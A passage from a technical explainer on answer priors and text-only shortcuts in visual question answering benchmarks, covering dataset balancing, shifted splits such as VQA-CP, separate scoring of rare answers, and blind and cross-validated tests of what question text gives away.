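Balancing answers within a category can still leave shortcuts tied to particular objects, as CV-Bench's depth questions show. Brown and colleagues found that books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. Bookcases usually stand against a wall, so the pattern probably reflects how rooms are arranged as much as a mistake by the benchmark's builders.

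Suppose the correct option comes first in exactly half of each group, and that no question involves both objects.

| Rule | Questions with books (64) | Questions with a bookcase (42) | All 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first option | 32 right | 21 right | 53 right (50%) |
| Pick the books, reject the bookcase | 60 right | 42 right | 102 right (96%) |

The position of the answer is perfectly balanced, but a model can still get 96% right without the images. To remove the clue, a builder would have to make each object the closer one in half of its own questions. Downsampling can do this for books, but it leaves only 8 of the 64 questions. It can't do this for the bookcase, which is never the closer object, so the builder would have to find or take photographs where it is. Removing questions can also create new answer priors, as Brown and colleagues warn about their own pruning of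 VSI-Bench.

When every object is balanced, a model can still use the combination of objects as a clue. In this invented set, each object appears in 40 questions and is the closer one in 20 of them.

| Objects in the question | Questions | Closer object |
|---|---|---|
| Book and chair | 20 | book |
| Chair and lamp | 20 | chair |
| Lamp and book | 20 | lamp |

Knowing that a question involves a book doesn't help a model predict whether the book is closer. But the pair of objects always determines the answer, so a model that memorizes the answer for each of the three pairs scores 100%. The builder therefore has to balance the answers within each pair, and a benchmark with 100 kinds of object has 4,950 pairs.

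### Can balancing ever be complete?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that trying to balance away every shortcut cannot produce a good result. They focus on language tasks and training data, but cite VQA v2 and GQA as examples of balanced datasets. Their example is a training set of four phrases that a model must label as positive or negative.

| Phrase | Label |
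|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then mislabel "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive. To prevent that, the builder must balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on.

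Continued balancing eventually leaves nothing in the data to learn. This happens if the builder adds "very good" with a negative label and does the same for the other three phrases, so that every pair is balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance would remove all the misleading patterns and keep the useful ones, and whether a builder could find it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that fully balanced data is desirable. People leave most of what they mean unsaid and rely on others to fill in the likely context. Someone who asks who the president is, without giving a year or a country, expects the obvious answer. A model trained on data in which elephants are taller than zebras only half the time would have no sensible default assumption about their heights. However, they think a model should not use social stereotypes as defaults.

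"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" recommends richer contexts in the data, less training on large task-specific datasets, and letting a model decline to answer or ask for more information, rather than more balancing. When a model must always choose an answer, there is no penalty for guessing. In one example, a sentiment model was 99.99% confident that a film review was positive, though the review said only that the film had been a great surprise and different from what the writer expected.

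The argument that balancing destroys the task applies less directly to visual questions. In a language task, the text is the only evidence, so balancing every combination of words leaves nothing to predict the answer from. In visual question answering, the answer is supposed to depend on the image too. A builder can pair each question with two images that give different answers, as in VQA v2. This balances every word and combination of words in the question, while the answer can still be learned from the image. The method is limited by the supply of suitable pictures, such as photographs of blue bananas, and it doesn't remove patterns in the images themselves.

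### A balanced test with unbalanced training data

The objection about useful knowledge applies mainly to balanced training data. A test with as many green bananas as yellow ones doesn't change what a model has learned about their usual colour. It only prevents the model from getting most answers right with that knowledge alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky encourage builders to keep making test sets, and to make them larger. Hudson and Manning consider an educated guess legitimate when there is no other information, and want a balanced test for that reason. They criticise tests that deliberately reverse the training set's common answers, because they think such tests may unfairly penalise a model for what it learned.

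Brown and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for models that process images and text come without training data. Their builders therefore control only the test, and the models have learned their expectations from other data.

Still, the VQA v2 results are some evidence that balanced training helps too. With about the same amount of data, balanced training raised the three image models' scores on the balanced test by 1.6 to 1.9 points and the question-only model's by 0.1. If the gain had come simply from learning the new test's common answers, the question-only model should have shared in it. These were small models from 2016 or earlier that learned the task from this one dataset, so the benefit may not carry over to models with broad pretraining.

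A score on a balanced test doesn't estimate how often a model is right in ordinary use. Suppose a model names the colour correctly for 98% of yellow bananas and 60% of others, and 95% of the bananas that people photograph are yellow. In ordinary use it is right 96% of the time (0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60), but on a test with equal numbers of yellow and non-yellow bananas it scores 79%. The 96% figure matters for sorting ordinary photographs, and the 79% figure for judging whether the model looks at the banana. Readers can work out both if the benchmark's builders publish accuracy separately for common and rare answers.

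## Test sets whose common answers differ from those in training

A balanced test makes the answers in a category about equally common. A shifted split works differently. The builder divides the questions so that the common answers in training are not the common answers in the test:

P(answer given category, in training) ≠ P(answer given category, in the test)

The test answers can still be heavily skewed, as in this invented set of questions about the colour of buses.

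| Answer | Training | Ordinary test | Balanced test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| White | 20% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Blue | 15% | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Green | 5% | 5% | 25% | 60% |

A model that always answers "red" scores 60% on the ordinary test, 25% on the balanced one and 5% on the shifted one. But the shifted test still has a majority baseline of 60%, which anyone who knows that the most common answer is now "green" can reach by always giving that answer.

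Shifting the common answers between training and test also takes less work than balancing them, because the builder only has to divide existing questions in a new way, without finding new images or discarding most of the data.

### VQA-CP

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, applied this idea to both versions of the VQA dataset and called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They pointed out that VQA v2 had weakened the answer priors but kept them similar in training and test, so a model could still profit from whatever remained. Their procedure had three steps:

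1. They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into a different group.
2. They put one group in the test set, then searched for the group that covered the most words still missing from training and put that one in the training set.
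3. They repeated this until the test set held about a third of the data, and added the remaining groups to the training set.

No group is split between training and test, so a given combination of opening words and answer occurs in only one of them. In the version made from VQA v2, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. Because of the second step, about 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers.

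The table shows the accuracy of six models from 2017 or earlier, each trained and tested once on VQA v2 and once on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer for the opening words | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question-only network | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Similar design, with image | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| NMN | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| SAN | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

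The score in the first row stays above zero even though no combination of question opening and answer appears in both the training and test sets. This is because the annotators sometimes disagreed, and an answer that only a few of them gave still earns some credit.

All the models lost between 23 and 32 points, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much a model ignored the image. SAN lost 27.1 points, the same as the question-only network, so its lead over that network stayed at 9.0 points. MCB's lead grew from 16.7 to 20.4 points, while the simplest image model's lead shrank from 8.6 to 3.8. The split is more useful for separating models with similar scores on VQA v2, where NMN, SAN and the simplest image model were within half a point of one another. On VQA-CP, their scores spanned almost 8 points.

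Accuracy fell most on yes/no questions. MCB dropped from 77.9% to 41.0% on these, which is worse than random guessing, and from 51.8% to 40.6% on open questions.

Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA, a model based on SAN that predicts the type of answer a question needs separately from recognizing what is in the picture. GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 25.0% for SAN. Nearly all of that gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. Accuracy on open questions rose by 0.4 points, and on the ordinary VQA v2 split GVQA scored almost 4 points lower than SAN.

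### Winning by reversing the guesses

A gain of that kind is ambiguous, according to Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In VQA-CP, answers that are common after certain opening words in training are rare after those words in the test, and the other way round.
2. Agrawal and colleagues published the procedure, so anyone who designs a method for VQA-CP can know this.
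3. A method can therefore raise its score by making the common training answers less likely, whatever the picture shows.
4. So a higher score on VQA-CP doesn't by itself show that a method makes better use of images.

The third premise is the one that needs evidence, and Teney and colleagues tested it with methods that they designed to be useless in practice. One draws an answer at random, with odds that reverse the training frequencies:

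P(model gives an answer) ∝ 1 / P(answer given opening words, in training)

Suppose 95% of the training answers after "Is there a" are "no" and 5% are "yes". The weights are then 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 for "no" and 1/0.05 = 20 for "yes", so the method answers "yes" 95% of the time without using the image or the rest of the question.

A second method takes an ordinary trained model, BUTD, and outputs its second-ranked answer instead of its first. A third, which is closer to the methods researchers were publishing, also shows BUTD each question with a random image during training and penalises the model for giving the answer that was correct for the original image. The table compares these methods with the best overall result among the published methods the team listed. The last column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions that were held out from the training set and have the same common answers.

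| Method | Yes/no | Number | Open | All test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 37.6% |
| Random, reversed frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| BUTD | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| BUTD without its first choice | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
| BUTD with random-image penalty | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |
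| Learned-Mixin+H (published) | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 52.0% | – |

Random answers with reversed frequencies beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, which confirms the premise for those questions. Random answers fail on open questions, which have too many possible answers for a random draw to be right.

BUTD's first choice on yes/no questions is right 43% of the time, so its second choice should be right about 57% of the time, or slightly more where annotators disagreed, but the table lists 82.4%. The two figures probably come from different stages of training. Teney and colleagues followed the usual practice, which they describe as flawed, of reporting each method at the stage where it scored highest on the test set.

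VQA-CP has no validation set, the separate set of questions that researchers normally use to choose a model's settings, so many designers used the test set instead. This defeats the purpose of a shifted split, which is to imitate a situation where nobody knows the test's answer distribution in advance. It can also lead a designer to reverse the guesses unintentionally. When Teney and colleagues increased the weight of the random-image penalty from 5 to 12, the overall test score rose from 51.2% to 55.4%, so a designer tuning on that score would pick 12. But accuracy fell from 46.0% to 44.2% on open questions and from 59.3% to 54.2% on held-out training questions.

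To check that their methods still worked on ordinary data, researchers usually trained a new copy of the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more even and there is little to reverse. With the penalty at 12, the new copy scored only 2.7 points less than ordinary BUTD on VQA v2, while the copy trained on VQA-CP scored 10.5 points less than BUTD on the held-out questions. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and judging methods mainly by open questions.

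Some of the published gains remain under this stricter comparison. On open questions alone, the gradient supervision method improved accuracy by about 1.4 points on both the shifted test and the held-out questions. Another method, unshuffling, gained 4.7 points on the shifted test but lost 0.8 on the held-out questions. These gains are small, but reversing the guesses would not produce them.

### How WebQA divides its image questions

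WebQA's builders shifted part of their benchmark and divided the rest at random, as Bing describes.

| Questions | How the builders divided them |
|---|---|
| Colour, shape and number | Partitioned the answers so that the training majority doesn't carry over to the test |
| Yes/no and choices between named things | Trained several models on ten random splits and put the consistently difficult questions in the test |
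| Other image questions | At random |
| Text questions | At random |

The colour, shape and number questions are split much as in VQA-CP, but they are grouped by whole category instead of by opening words. If "red" is the most common colour in training, a model that answers "red" by default will do badly in the test. The split is less effective against knowledge learned elsewhere. If the test contains lawns, a model that learned in pretraining that lawns are green can still use that knowledge.

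The same partition would not work for yes/no questions. If every "yes" went into training and every "no" into the test, a model would never see the answer "no" in training, and always answering "no" would score 100% on the test. A choice question names its possible answers, such as two festivals, so there is often no common answer to shift. The builders presumably selected these questions by difficulty for these reasons. Using ten splits helps separate questions that are generally hard from those a model happened to miss once.

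A question can be difficult because the picture is hard to make out or because the wording suggests the wrong answer. A model that relies on wording will consistently fail the second kind, so a benchmark builder who looks for questions the model consistently fails is likely to collect them. Suppose the builder has 1,000 yes/no questions, and the wording suggests the right answer to 700 of them. The builder then selects 300 difficult questions for the test, mostly ones with misleading wording.

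| Set | Wording suggests the right answer | Wording suggests the wrong answer | Score from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Training | 650 | 50 | 93% |
| Test | 50 | 250 | 17% |

The selection reverses the clue in the test set. It also strengthens the clue in the training set, because it removes most of the exceptions that could have taught a model not to rely on the question's wording.

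WebQA may be similar. Chang and colleagues ran a version of VLP without any sources, and it appears to have scored about 16% on the yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. If each output contained one clear "yes" or "no", flipping every answer would score about 84% without an image, a description or a passage.

The assumption matters because WebQA's models write full sentences, and a sentence can leave out both words. In general:

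flipped score = 100% − original score − share of outputs without one clear answer

If 30% of VLP's outputs gave no clear answer and received no credit, reversing the remaining answers would give a score of only 54%, little better than guessing.

If all the outputs were clear, the score also gives a minimum for the share of misleading questions. Suppose the wording leads VLP to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and leaves it guessing evenly on the rest. A score of 16% then means that misleading questions exceed helpful ones by 84 − 16 = 68 percentage points, so at least 68% of the yes/no questions would have misleading wording. Selecting difficult items would have reversed the prior instead of removing it, the weakness that Teney and colleagues found in VQA-CP.

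The questions are still useful, because a model that reads the pictures correctly has no reason to do badly on them, and a model that relies on wording will do very badly unless its designer flips its answers. But a designer could do that after learning how the builders chose the questions, or after seeing a very low score on the leaderboard, so a high score could also come from flipped answers. The builders could detect this by adding a random sample of yes/no questions and scoring it separately, since flipping the answers would raise the score on the original questions and lower it on the random sample.

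Selecting for difficulty can leave a pattern in the answers even when people write the questions. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) presents questions that people wrote to make a model fail. Most models that used the images did no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer in each category, even on yes/no questions. Further training on the benchmark's validation questions raised one model's accuracy from 28.7% to 33.1% and another's from 27.4% to 32.9%. The models may have learned the set's common answers, become better at that kind of question, or both. The same uncertainty applies when a builder repeatedly filters out the questions that a model gets right.

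### Scoring rare and common answers separately

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduces GQA-OOD, a benchmark that keeps the questions and training set of GQA and changes only the evaluation. It reports separate scores for common and rare answers. Whether an answer counts as common depends on the subject, so red is common for a rose but rare for a violet.

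GQA-OOD uses GQA's local groups, such as questions about the colour of apples, but includes only those with uneven answers, meaning that the entropy of the answers is below 90% of the maximum for that number of answers. Within a group, an answer is rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

After smoothing, the apple colours from the discussion of GQA were 160 red, 100 green, 60 yellow and 20 brown. Their entropy is 1.71 bits out of a possible 2, or 86%, so the group qualifies. The average count is 85, which puts the cutoff at 1.2 × 85 = 102 and makes red the only common answer. Green counts as rare even though it is the right answer to 29% of the questions.

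RUBi and Learned-Mixin, in the last two rows below, are methods that other researchers had designed to reduce reliance on common answers.

| Model | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest training answer | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Question-only network | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| BUTD | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| LXMERT | 57.7% | 49.8% |
| BUTD with RUBi | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| BUTD with Learned-Mixin | 35.9% | 32.2% |

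Both scores come from the same trained model, so a method that just avoided common answers would raise one score and lower the other. GQA-OOD also has a validation set divided the same way, so designers can tune their methods without using the test set.

RUBi and Learned-Mixin lowered both scores. Learned-Mixin had raised BUTD's accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0%, but here it lowered BUTD's accuracy on rare answers by almost 10 points. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that gains on VQA-CP don't reflect how a model handles rare answers. The comparison is imperfect because they removed one of Learned-Mixin's original components to improve its results on GQA, and because GQA's training answers are already smoothed, which left less bias to remove.

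In earlier work on VQA-CP, some methods raised models' scores by training them to attend to the parts of an image that people considered relevant. Another team then made a model attend to random parts and found that this worked at least as well, so the original gains probably didn't come from attending to the relevant parts.

The separate scores can also show a difference that barely appears in overall accuracy. Kervadec and colleagues trained BUTD on GQA's balanced training set and, separately, on equally small portions of the original unbalanced data. Overall accuracy was 60.7% with balanced training and 59.8% with unbalanced training. On rare answers it was 45.4% and 41.9%, and with the strictest cutoff for rarity, 24.6% and 18.3%.

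Rare answers may be harder for reasons other than the prior, perhaps because unusual objects are hard to recognise. To examine this, Kervadec and colleagues gave one model the annotators' list of objects in place of the picture. Its accuracy hardly changed as they made the definition of "rare" stricter, while the accuracy of the other models eventually fell to about 30 points below their overall scores. With the strictest cutoff, LXMERT wrongly gave a common answer to 42% of the questions whose correct answers were rare. These results suggest that much of the reliance on common answers comes from poor vision, since a model that can't tell whether an apple is green or yellow might reasonably guess "red".

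### Models with no dedicated training set

Most current models are tested on a benchmark without using its training set. For these models, the shift in common answers between the training and test sets doesn't apply, and WebQA's test set is just a test set in which some answers are more common than others.

WebQA's difficult questions also reflect the models of 2021. A newer model that never learned the patterns in WebQA's training set would not necessarily score 16% without the sources. A tester can check by running it without them. A score near 50% on the yes/no questions would mean that flipping the model's answers gains nothing. A much lower score would mean that the wording misleads this model too, probably through general knowledge.

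The split serves its original purpose again when a developer fine-tunes a model on the benchmark's training questions. Brown and colleagues gave their video model extra training before testing it on VSI-Bench. If the common answers in that training had differed from VSI-Bench's, the model would have lost any part of its gain that came from learning common answers.

A benchmark builder can score common and uncommon answers separately without a training set. How often an answer occurs in ordinary photographs is a rough guide to which answers a model is likely to favour, so the builder can use it to decide which ones count as common. For yes/no questions, the builder can score those whose correct answer is "Yes" separately from those whose correct answer is "No". *ColorBlindnessEval* (2025), which uses pictures of numbers like those in colour-blindness tests, gives models some prompts with the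 correct number and others with a wrong one. Claude 3 Haiku and the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision were among the models that tended to answer "No" to both. A model that always answers "No" scores 0% on prompts with the correct number and 100% on those with a wrong one. If there are equally many of each, it averages 50%, the same as random guessing.

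## Measuring what the question text alone gives away

Balancing and shifting deal with patterns that a builder already suspects, such as too many answers of "2". To find patterns nobody suspected, a builder can test a model on the benchmark's text alone. The three main ways to do this differ in what the model has learned beforehand.

| Test | What a high score can reveal | What the test can miss |
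|---|---|---|
| Prompt an existing model without the images | General knowledge, memorised questions, familiar cues in the wording | Patterns peculiar to the benchmark that the model hasn't learned |
| Train a question-only model on separate questions | Patterns that the training and test questions share | Patterns that arose when the builder selected the test questions |
| Train a question-only model on part of the test set and score it on the rest | Patterns within the test set, wherever they came from | Patterns too rare to learn from a small test set |

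Suppose a builder writes 10,000 questions, including some that ask whether a lamp is on or off, with each answer correct equally often. Reviewers then keep the 1,000 clearest questions as the test set. If lamps are easier to make out when they are lit, "on" becomes a good guess in the test set but not in the other 9,000 questions. Only a model trained on the test questions themselves can learn this pattern.

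### Prompting a model without the image

Prompting is the easiest of these tests to run because it needs no training. The experiments in which frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images used prompting. The table lists Asadi and colleagues' accuracy figures for individual models, with the images and then without them, on MicroVQA (questions about microscope images) and two benchmarks discussed earlier.

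| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 43.8% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 76.0% → 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 44.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 68.0% → 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 32.1% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

Lucky guesses also inflate the share of accuracy that a model keeps without the images. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, but only 57% of its accuracy above chance, assuming every question has five options.

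Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images and lower without them, so the gap between its two scores was about twice as large on all three benchmarks. It may have made better use of the images, or it may have declined to answer more often when it had none. Asadi and colleagues state that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from images for every model on every benchmark, but in these figures it did not for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

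The prompts in these tests included instructions to answer from the image and select exactly one option, and they stayed the same when the images were missing. The instruction to guess lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy overall and in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, but raised it in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image draws on associations that it doesn't use when told to guess. The instruction might also just make the model more cautious, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

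Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The model may have been trained on these public benchmarks or descriptions of them, which would explain the increase. Prompting alone can't distinguish the effect of such exposure from that of medical knowledge.

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. They gave only the text of each question to five small commercial and open models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected eight answers per question from each model. The average score was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. They treated a question as not needing its image if more than half of its 40 answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. By this rule, 40.7% of the questions didn't need their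 images.

That share probably includes some questions that do need the image. If all five models prefer the same option for no good reason, they will all be right by coincidence on about a quarter of four-option questions, and those questions will count as answerable without the image. On the other hand, larger models know more and might answer questions without the image that these five could not.

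Yuan and colleagues removed these questions, those that nearly every model answered correctly with the image, and those with faulty labels, which left 7,262 questions. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, partly because removing questions that most models get right necessarily lowers their scores. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full and reduced sets. Questions that don't need an image can therefore make models look much better at vision without changing their ranking much.

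Blind scores are much lower on some newer benchmarks. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz et al., 2026) presents PoVisLE, 2,366 hand-written questions about Polish culture and language. Its builders had models try the questions without images and rewrote or dropped those the models could answer. Removing the images cut GPT-5.4's average over the three question formats from 65.9% to 27.9%, Claude Sonnet 5's from 65.6% to 17.9%, and that of Qwen3.5-397B, the best model tested, from 71.5% to 31.8%.

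On yes/no questions, the three models scored between 48% and 54% without the images, which is close to chance. Kołos and colleagues repeat each multiple-choice question with its options in different orders and give credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guessed would score 0.4% if it picked a new option at random each time, but about 23% if it kept the same option whatever the order, since the questions have 4.3 options on average. GPT-5.4's blind score of 24.0% is thus about what one would expect from consistent guessing, and Qwen3.5-397B's 29.1% is only a little higher.

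Accuracy also hides how much the wording helps on each question. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, measure this with an index based on the probability that a model gives to the correct answer:

index = log P(correct answer given the question) − log P(correct answer given "What is the answer?")

For the small model Ovis2.5-2B, the average index was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. If the logarithms are natural, the question typically multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and 1.3 on MedXpertQA, but reduced it by a third on VQA-RAD. Some of the increase may come from the format, since a multiple-choice question limits the answer to a few letters.

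Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that models answer without images in two ways. A model may infer the answer from the text, as the index suggests for MMMU-Pro, or it may internally represent an image that isn't there and answer from that. They found that a simple classifier can partly predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would stay the same without the image, and it does so best on VQA-RAD, where the wording helps least. They present this as a hypothesis because the results are correlations and the labels are approximate. A model that reads a scan correctly but would have guessed the same answer without it gets the same label as one that ignored the scan.

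### Training on separate questions

A prompted model can use only what it learned in earlier training. To measure what a model could learn from the benchmark's own patterns, a tester can train a question-only model on the training set and score it on the test set. Asadi and colleagues did this with the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, training Qwen2.5-3B on 100,000 of its questions and answers. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data probably didn't include the test questions.

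The text-only model outscored the radiologists and every frontier multimodal model in the comparison. It also wrote explanations of its answers that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations, even though it had no access to the X-rays.

The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions and options contain patterns that carry over from training to test. It is weaker evidence about the radiologists, who presumably answered from the scans and had no reason to learn which options tend to be correct. The text-only model, by contrast, was trained on 100,000 questions in the same style. The result also doesn't show that a multimodal model given the X-rays would use the same patterns.

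Researchers met this problem earlier in language tasks. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers that received only the hypothesis scored well above chance on SNLI, a popular dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes how Srikanth and Rudinger asked in 2022 whether models that receive both sentences rely on the same cues. They proposed checking this with counterfactuals, which are altered inputs. For an image question, a tester could change the picture so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

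### The Test-set Stress-Test

Many benchmarks for multimodal models have no training set, and a separate set can miss patterns like the lit lamps. Brown and colleagues therefore train on the test set itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test uses cross-validation, which keeps the questions that a model trains on apart from those that it answers:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
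2. Train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Score the model on the fifth fold. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the partial credit for the model's answer.
4. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different fold held out, until every question has a score.
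5. Average the scores, and subtract the average that the untrained model gets on the same questions.

gain = score after training on the other folds − score before training

Subtracting the model's probability for an answer before training on the benchmark from its probability afterward separates what it learned from what it already knew. In CV-Bench's questions about books, for example, the books are nearly always the closer object. Before training, the model might give "books" a probability of 0.5. After training on four folds, it might give "books" 0.9 in a question from the fifth, a gain of 0.4. For a question about the height of a refrigerator, the model might already do well before training, so the gain would be small.

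The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. The table includes GPT-4o's blind accuracy for comparison, although the other columns show probabilities.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 | – |
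| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU, multiple-choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

The untrained model scores about 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, so a blind prompt would make them look equally safe, although their low scores have different causes. On VSI-Bench, the untrained model has to guess because general knowledge doesn't help it work out which of several objects appears first in a video of someone's flat. But software wrote most of these questions from templates, and certain objects tend to come early or late in the correct order. A model trained on four folds can use that tendency in the fifth. MMStar's low starting score comes from how its builders chose the questions: they collected ones that language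 models had failed to answer without the image, then reviewed them by hand. The small gain from training suggests that these questions have few regularities in common.

On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answers more than half of the questions correctly without the image. But training on other MMMU questions barely raises the blind score, presumably because knowing the answer to a chemistry question doesn't help with one about art history. The score mostly reflects what the model learned in pretraining.

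However, the figure of −0.7 depends on how the answers are scored. When Brown and colleagues counted correct choices instead of averaging probabilities, MMMU's gain was 5.4 points. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives the correct options in two questions probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 before training, then 0.45 and 0.40 after it, and the correct option is now the most probable one in each question. The average probability falls from 0.50 to 0.43, but the number of correct answers rises from one to two. MMMU also had only 847 multiple-choice questions in this test, so the model had far fewer examples to learn from than on VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the result as a lower limit on what a better model could learn.

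CV-Bench's gain is uncertain too. The untrained model often began its replies with a word instead of an option letter, and the scoring treated such replies as random guesses. Counting these replies as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would come from the model learning to reply with a letter. Repeated runs gave gains between about 13 and 18 points.

Random folds can also split questions about the same room between the training and test sets. A model that learns from one answer that the sofa appears before the lamp and the television can reuse that fact for another question about the same video, without learning a pattern that holds across the benchmark. Brown and colleagues checked for this by keeping all the questions about a room in the same fold. The gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of it comes from patterns that hold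 across rooms.

They also built a version that makes the patterns easier to identify by replacing the language model with a random forest, a simple statistical model that works from features such as the object named in the question and the average answer for that object in the other folds. On questions about object size, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a constant answer, and relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm along their longest side with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so anyone who knows the average can answer without the video. Knowing the average helps little for ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

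Keeping rooms together lowered the random forest's overall score from 43.0% to 38.8%, a larger drop than the language model's. Most of the random forest's drop came from questions about the order in which objects appear, where the answer to one question about a video helps most in answering another about the same video.

The test also scores each question individually, which helps a builder decide which ones to remove or rewrite. These individual scores are less dependable than the average. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with Llama-3-8B, the two models' rankings of the questions had a correlation of only 0.58.

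### Patterns that need both parts of the question

All three tests can miss a pattern that appears only when a model combines the text with the rest of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code letter to each SNLI premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two letters together gave the correct label.

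| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | implied | neither | contradicted |
| **Premise has C** | contradicted | implied | neither |
| **Premise has E** | neither | contradicted | implied |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a model given only one of the letters can do no better than guess. A model given both can look up the label without reading either sentence.

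Real data can contain weaker versions of this. On the original SNLI, a model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the questions it had previously failed. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". The noun is unrelated to crying, but premises in the training data that end in "camera" often describe people smiling at one, so the model correctly answered that the premise contradicted the hypothesis.

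PoVisLE has a similar weakness in its multiple-choice questions. Kołos and colleagues removed the question and left the image and the options.

| Multiple-choice accuracy | Complete question | Without the image | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.9% | 29.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 24.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3% | 4.4% | 53.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 could answer more than half of these questions without seeing the question text, probably because the correct option often fits the picture better than the others. Judged by the blind scores alone, the questions seem to require careful use of the image. Chao and colleagues tried to prevent this flaw by adding decoys that fit the image.

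### Mining rules from words and objects

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched for such combined patterns in VQA v2, the dataset in which most questions have two images with different answers. Pairing removes clues from the question's wording, but a model may still be able to answer from a few words and an object in the picture. Their search worked as follows:

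1. An object detector listed the objects in each image.
2. For each training example, they recorded the words in the question, the detected objects and the correct answer.
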